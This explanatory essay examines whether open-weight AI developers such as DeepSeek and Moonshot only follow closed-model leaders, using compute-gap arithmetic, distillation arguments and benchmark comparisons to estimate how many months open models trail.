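In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025), Amodei described V3 as "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. On that trend, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much as Sonnet had. He thought V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. Amodei said Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million.

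A model can be on that cost curve and still contain some of the inventions that keep costs falling, as Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 did. He praised DeepSeek's work on the key-value cache and on mixtures of experts, and expected American laboratories to adopt any of it they had not already discovered. He was less impressed by R1, which he said essentially replicated o1.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, objects that Amodei made DeepSeek look further behind by using the original Sonnet's release date but a later version's coding skill. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests had called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1".

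Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's "extremely good engineering" in Paris on 9 February but saw "no actual new scientific advance", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. He added that Google and DeepMind had invented many of the techniques DeepSeek used, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'* (2025).

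Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in late January that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from free software such as PyTorch, and that its researchers "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work". Because DeepSeek published the results, he wrote, everyone else could benefit too.

In July 2024, before V3 existed, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China should gradually become a contributor to new technology instead of a free rider, and that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing to get the same result, because weaker designs and training methods doubled the amount required and data doubled it again.

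All five men were also speaking for their companies. Altman and Amodei sell closed models, and Amodei's essay argues for tighter limits on selling chips to China. Meta and DeepSeek were giving their weights away. Altman made a partial concession on 31 January, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), but it was about how open OpenAI should be, not who had invented what.

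### Do followers add methods of their own?

The claim that followers merely build on leaders is false if it means that followers add no new methods. DeepSeek introduced latent attention and GRPO, Moonshot worked out how to train large models with Muon, and other developers have adopted all three. The claim could also mean that leaders never borrow from followers, or that followers can never overtake them.

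Hassabis's version is harder to refute because he denied only that there was new science. But few famous models would meet that standard. The first GPT and R1-Zero were both based on published methods, and their contribution was to show how much those methods could do.

It is more plausible that leaders make the big discoveries and followers the small ones. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models among the most notable innovations, and credits them all to OpenAI and Google. He allows that these discoveries may not have required much computing. The transformer didn't, since Google trained it on only eight GPUs.

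Amodei writes in his essay that leading companies often make smaller discoveries that improve compute efficiency by a factor of roughly 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. Moonshot estimates that Muon improves it by a factor of 2. An independent researcher invented Muon, and a follower made it work in large models.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many of the followers' published methods those companies had already found and kept private. DeepSeek's paper on latent attention shows that DeepSeek had the method in May 2024, but Google may already have had it. Outsiders can therefore show that followers invent things, but not how much those inventions added to what the leaders knew.

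### Does borrowing run only one way?

American companies have borrowed from Chinese ones. Cursor built Composer on Kimi's weights, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on Kimi's answers. But neither company led the field, so these cases show followers borrowing from each other. Much of the exchange among Chinese developers is also between followers. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks their habit of building on one another's ideas makes China the most likely place for a discovery that would put open models ahead.

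Leaders publish so little that evidence about them is thin. Ho argues that leaders can copy followers as easily as followers copy them, especially when the follower's model is open. He has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

Some researchers look for such borrowing by comparing vocabulary. They identify the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then draw a family tree that groups models with similar vocabulary. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on text by OpenAI's models to text by Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this, and caution seems right. The web now contains a lot of text by AI models, so a model can pick up phrases common in a rival's output even if its developer never queried the rival's product.

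Leaders also follow one another. Ho reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic followed much faster than DeepSeek did. Informal conversations might help, since Lambert says that researchers in Silicon Valley discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. A company can lead on one advance and follow on the next, so building on other people's work doesn't distinguish followers from leaders very well.

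### Can a follower overtake?

Followers have overtaken leaders before. OpenAI adopted Google's transformer and passed Google in language models within a few years. Anthropic followed OpenAI into reasoning models, and by December 2026 it had the highest-scoring model that the public could use. Both companies kept their best weights private and could afford enormous amounts of computing.

No open-weight developer has done the same overall. Tunguz (2026) compared the best open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and found that open models had never held a clear lead between 2023 and 2026. They have led on particular tests, however. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of a million tokens.

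In mid-2026, a company called Doubleword fitted a straight line to two years of data on open-weight models' shrinking lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. In its *Prediction* (2026), the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed Claude Fable 5.2, according to Raschka's figures.

But a model doesn't need to be the best to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue.

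### Ho's argument about the tenfold gap

Ho asks whether developers with much less computing power can ever catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must be ten times as efficient to match the leader. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the leader's advantage is still tenfold. Innovation, replication and distillation can close the gap only to the extent that they help the follower more than the leader.

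Ho doubts that followers innovate faster than leaders, and thinks the leaders are probably faster, if anything. Leaders can test more ideas, and some methods save more computing power at large scale. Leaders also pay better, and Ho puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a company short of chips has a good reason to gamble on methods that might save a lot of computing power, while a leader has more to lose if a huge training run fails.

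Replication saves a follower some research, but leaders can copy too, and replication takes time. A follower that understood every method in a new closed model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

Ho finds that only distillation clearly favours followers, because they have a stronger model to learn from. But he doubts that a several-fold saving can close a tenfold gap in compute, and leaders could reserve their best models for selected customers. He concludes that developers with little compute "probably can't fully make up for" their disadvantage, though he doesn't rule it out and calls his evidence limited.

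Distillation and copied methods could together explain the whole tenfold gap if, for example, the first saved a factor of 4 and the second a factor of 2.5. This would require that the two savings multiply in full and that the leader had neither. They probably overlap, though, because a follower that learns a skill from a teacher model's answers has less need for the method that produced the skill.

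A better reply is that a large gap in compute can be a short gap in time. If both developers' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows at the same rate,

lag in years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

Estimates of growth in training compute and methods imply that the leaders' effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A tenfold gap then puts a follower log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of 4, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to about four months. The shorter lag depends on the factor of 4, which is only one reading of "several-fold". Still, the calculation shows that Ho can be right about followers not catching up even if they stay only months behind.

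It may also explain why the leaders' margin hasn't grown. Lambert and many other specialists had expected the leaders' greater resources to widen it. Lambert suggests the reason may be the scaling laws, under which each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the compute.

The formula fails if the leader's growth speeds up and the follower's does not. Ho worried about this in April, because leading companies can run more copies of the best models to help with their research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the worry more serious. Followers can use AI in their research too, but they have fewer chips to run it on.

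### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best-known measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

That change is too small to mean much. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). But the interval around Kimi's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below GPT-5, which was over eight months old, to above GPT-5.4 Pro, which was six weeks old. The errors for different models are probably correlated, so the uncertainty about the lag is smaller than this, but it is still likely to be more than a month.

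The choice of tests matters even more, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. DeepSeek estimated its own model's lag from standard reasoning tests, on which V4 beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) covered five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking.

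| Measured by | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Standard reasoning tests | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
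| CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI used item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and fits them so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, got 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

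The average hides large differences between tests. These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent:

| Test | Held out from developers? | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | No | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
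| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 was close to the leaders on the public tests but far behind on the held-out ones. DeepSeek may have trained on the public test questions, or on many similar ones. But PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also test different skills from the other benchmarks, so unfamiliar questions may not fully explain the gap. V4 also did badly on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI doesn't count as held out. It solved 32% of these challenges, which CAISI took from a university's teaching platform, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

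CAISI belongs to a government that accuses DeepSeek of copying, but it took some care to be fair. It chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

A larger set of 17 benchmarks shows the same pattern. In spring 2026, open models were reaching a given score about 4 to 6 months after closed models on tests with public questions, and about 8 to 10 months after on tests with private questions. The figure for private tests may be too high. People who run these tests often use outside companies to host open models, so that the questions don't reach the developer, and some of those companies run the models badly. Some developers of closed models also had a chance to see questions from the supposedly private tests.

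AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

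The gap between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured, and measuring it on release days makes open developers look closest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

### Is the lag really steady?

Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the lag was holding at about six months, and he expected six to nine months to remain the norm. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* likewise reported no sign in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

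Other measurements disagree, even about whether the lag grew or shrank. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched a model nearly ten months older, and later fell to between two and three and a half months. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest just a month later, in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew. V3 was an ordinary model released when OpenAI already had o1, and R1 was DeepSeek's answer to o1, so a single release could greatly change the measured lag.

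R1 didn't match o1 on every test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that 11 months after OpenAI previewed o1, no open model had matched it on them. Measurements since early 2025 vary, but they show that open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by between two months and a year.

### Three explanations for the same lag

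Even a steady lag wouldn't show that followers copy, although copying could produce one. A follower that learns from a leader's product can't start until the product is on sale. If it then needs four months to collect the product's answers, train and test, it will stay four months behind however fast the leader improves.

Two developers could also discover the same things separately. They read the same papers and run similar experiments, but the one with fewer chips takes longer to run them and so reaches each result a few months later.

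Growth in compute could produce the lag even if followers and leaders had the same knowledge. By the formula above, a follower whose compute is a constant fraction of the leader's stays a constant time behind. Ho leans towards this explanation, guessing that the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much and so the gap in ability has stayed similar. The MIT finding that compute drives most progress at the frontier would support this explanation if its estimates of compute were more reliable.

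A real company probably fits all of these explanations to some degree, but they predict different things when circumstances change.

If a leader withheld its best model for six months, a developer that relied on answers from the leader's models would stall near the level of the last public one. A developer making its own discoveries would keep improving and might release the new ability first. To make this comparison, outsiders would need to know how capable the leader's unreleased model was, so capability curves like the one Kaplan published for Anthropic would be useful.

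Changes in the supply of chips would test the compute explanation. If export controls widened the gap in compute and the lag then grew by roughly the amount the formula predicts, compute would look like the main cause. Ho thought both could happen soon. Amazon's Ergo already suggests that compute isn't the only factor. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet Ergo was much further behind closed models on release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. But Amazon may have used little of its compute on Ergo, and it hasn't said how much.

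Researchers could also compare the models' mistakes. Two models that learned separately might both score 80% on a test but get different questions wrong. If a follower keeps giving the same odd wrong answers as one closed model, and not the wrong answers of others, it has probably learned from that model, directly or through text on the web. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared vocabulary, because a wrong answer to an obscure question is less likely to spread on its own than a word is.

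A follower's weak spots are harder to interpret. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave models 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models achieved full control in 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved it in none. The article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. Closed services refuse many requests for working attacks, so a company that trained mainly on their answers would have few good examples. But a company that relied on its own reinforcement learning would do just as badly if it had never built practice environments for writing exploits, or lacked the chips to run them for long enough.
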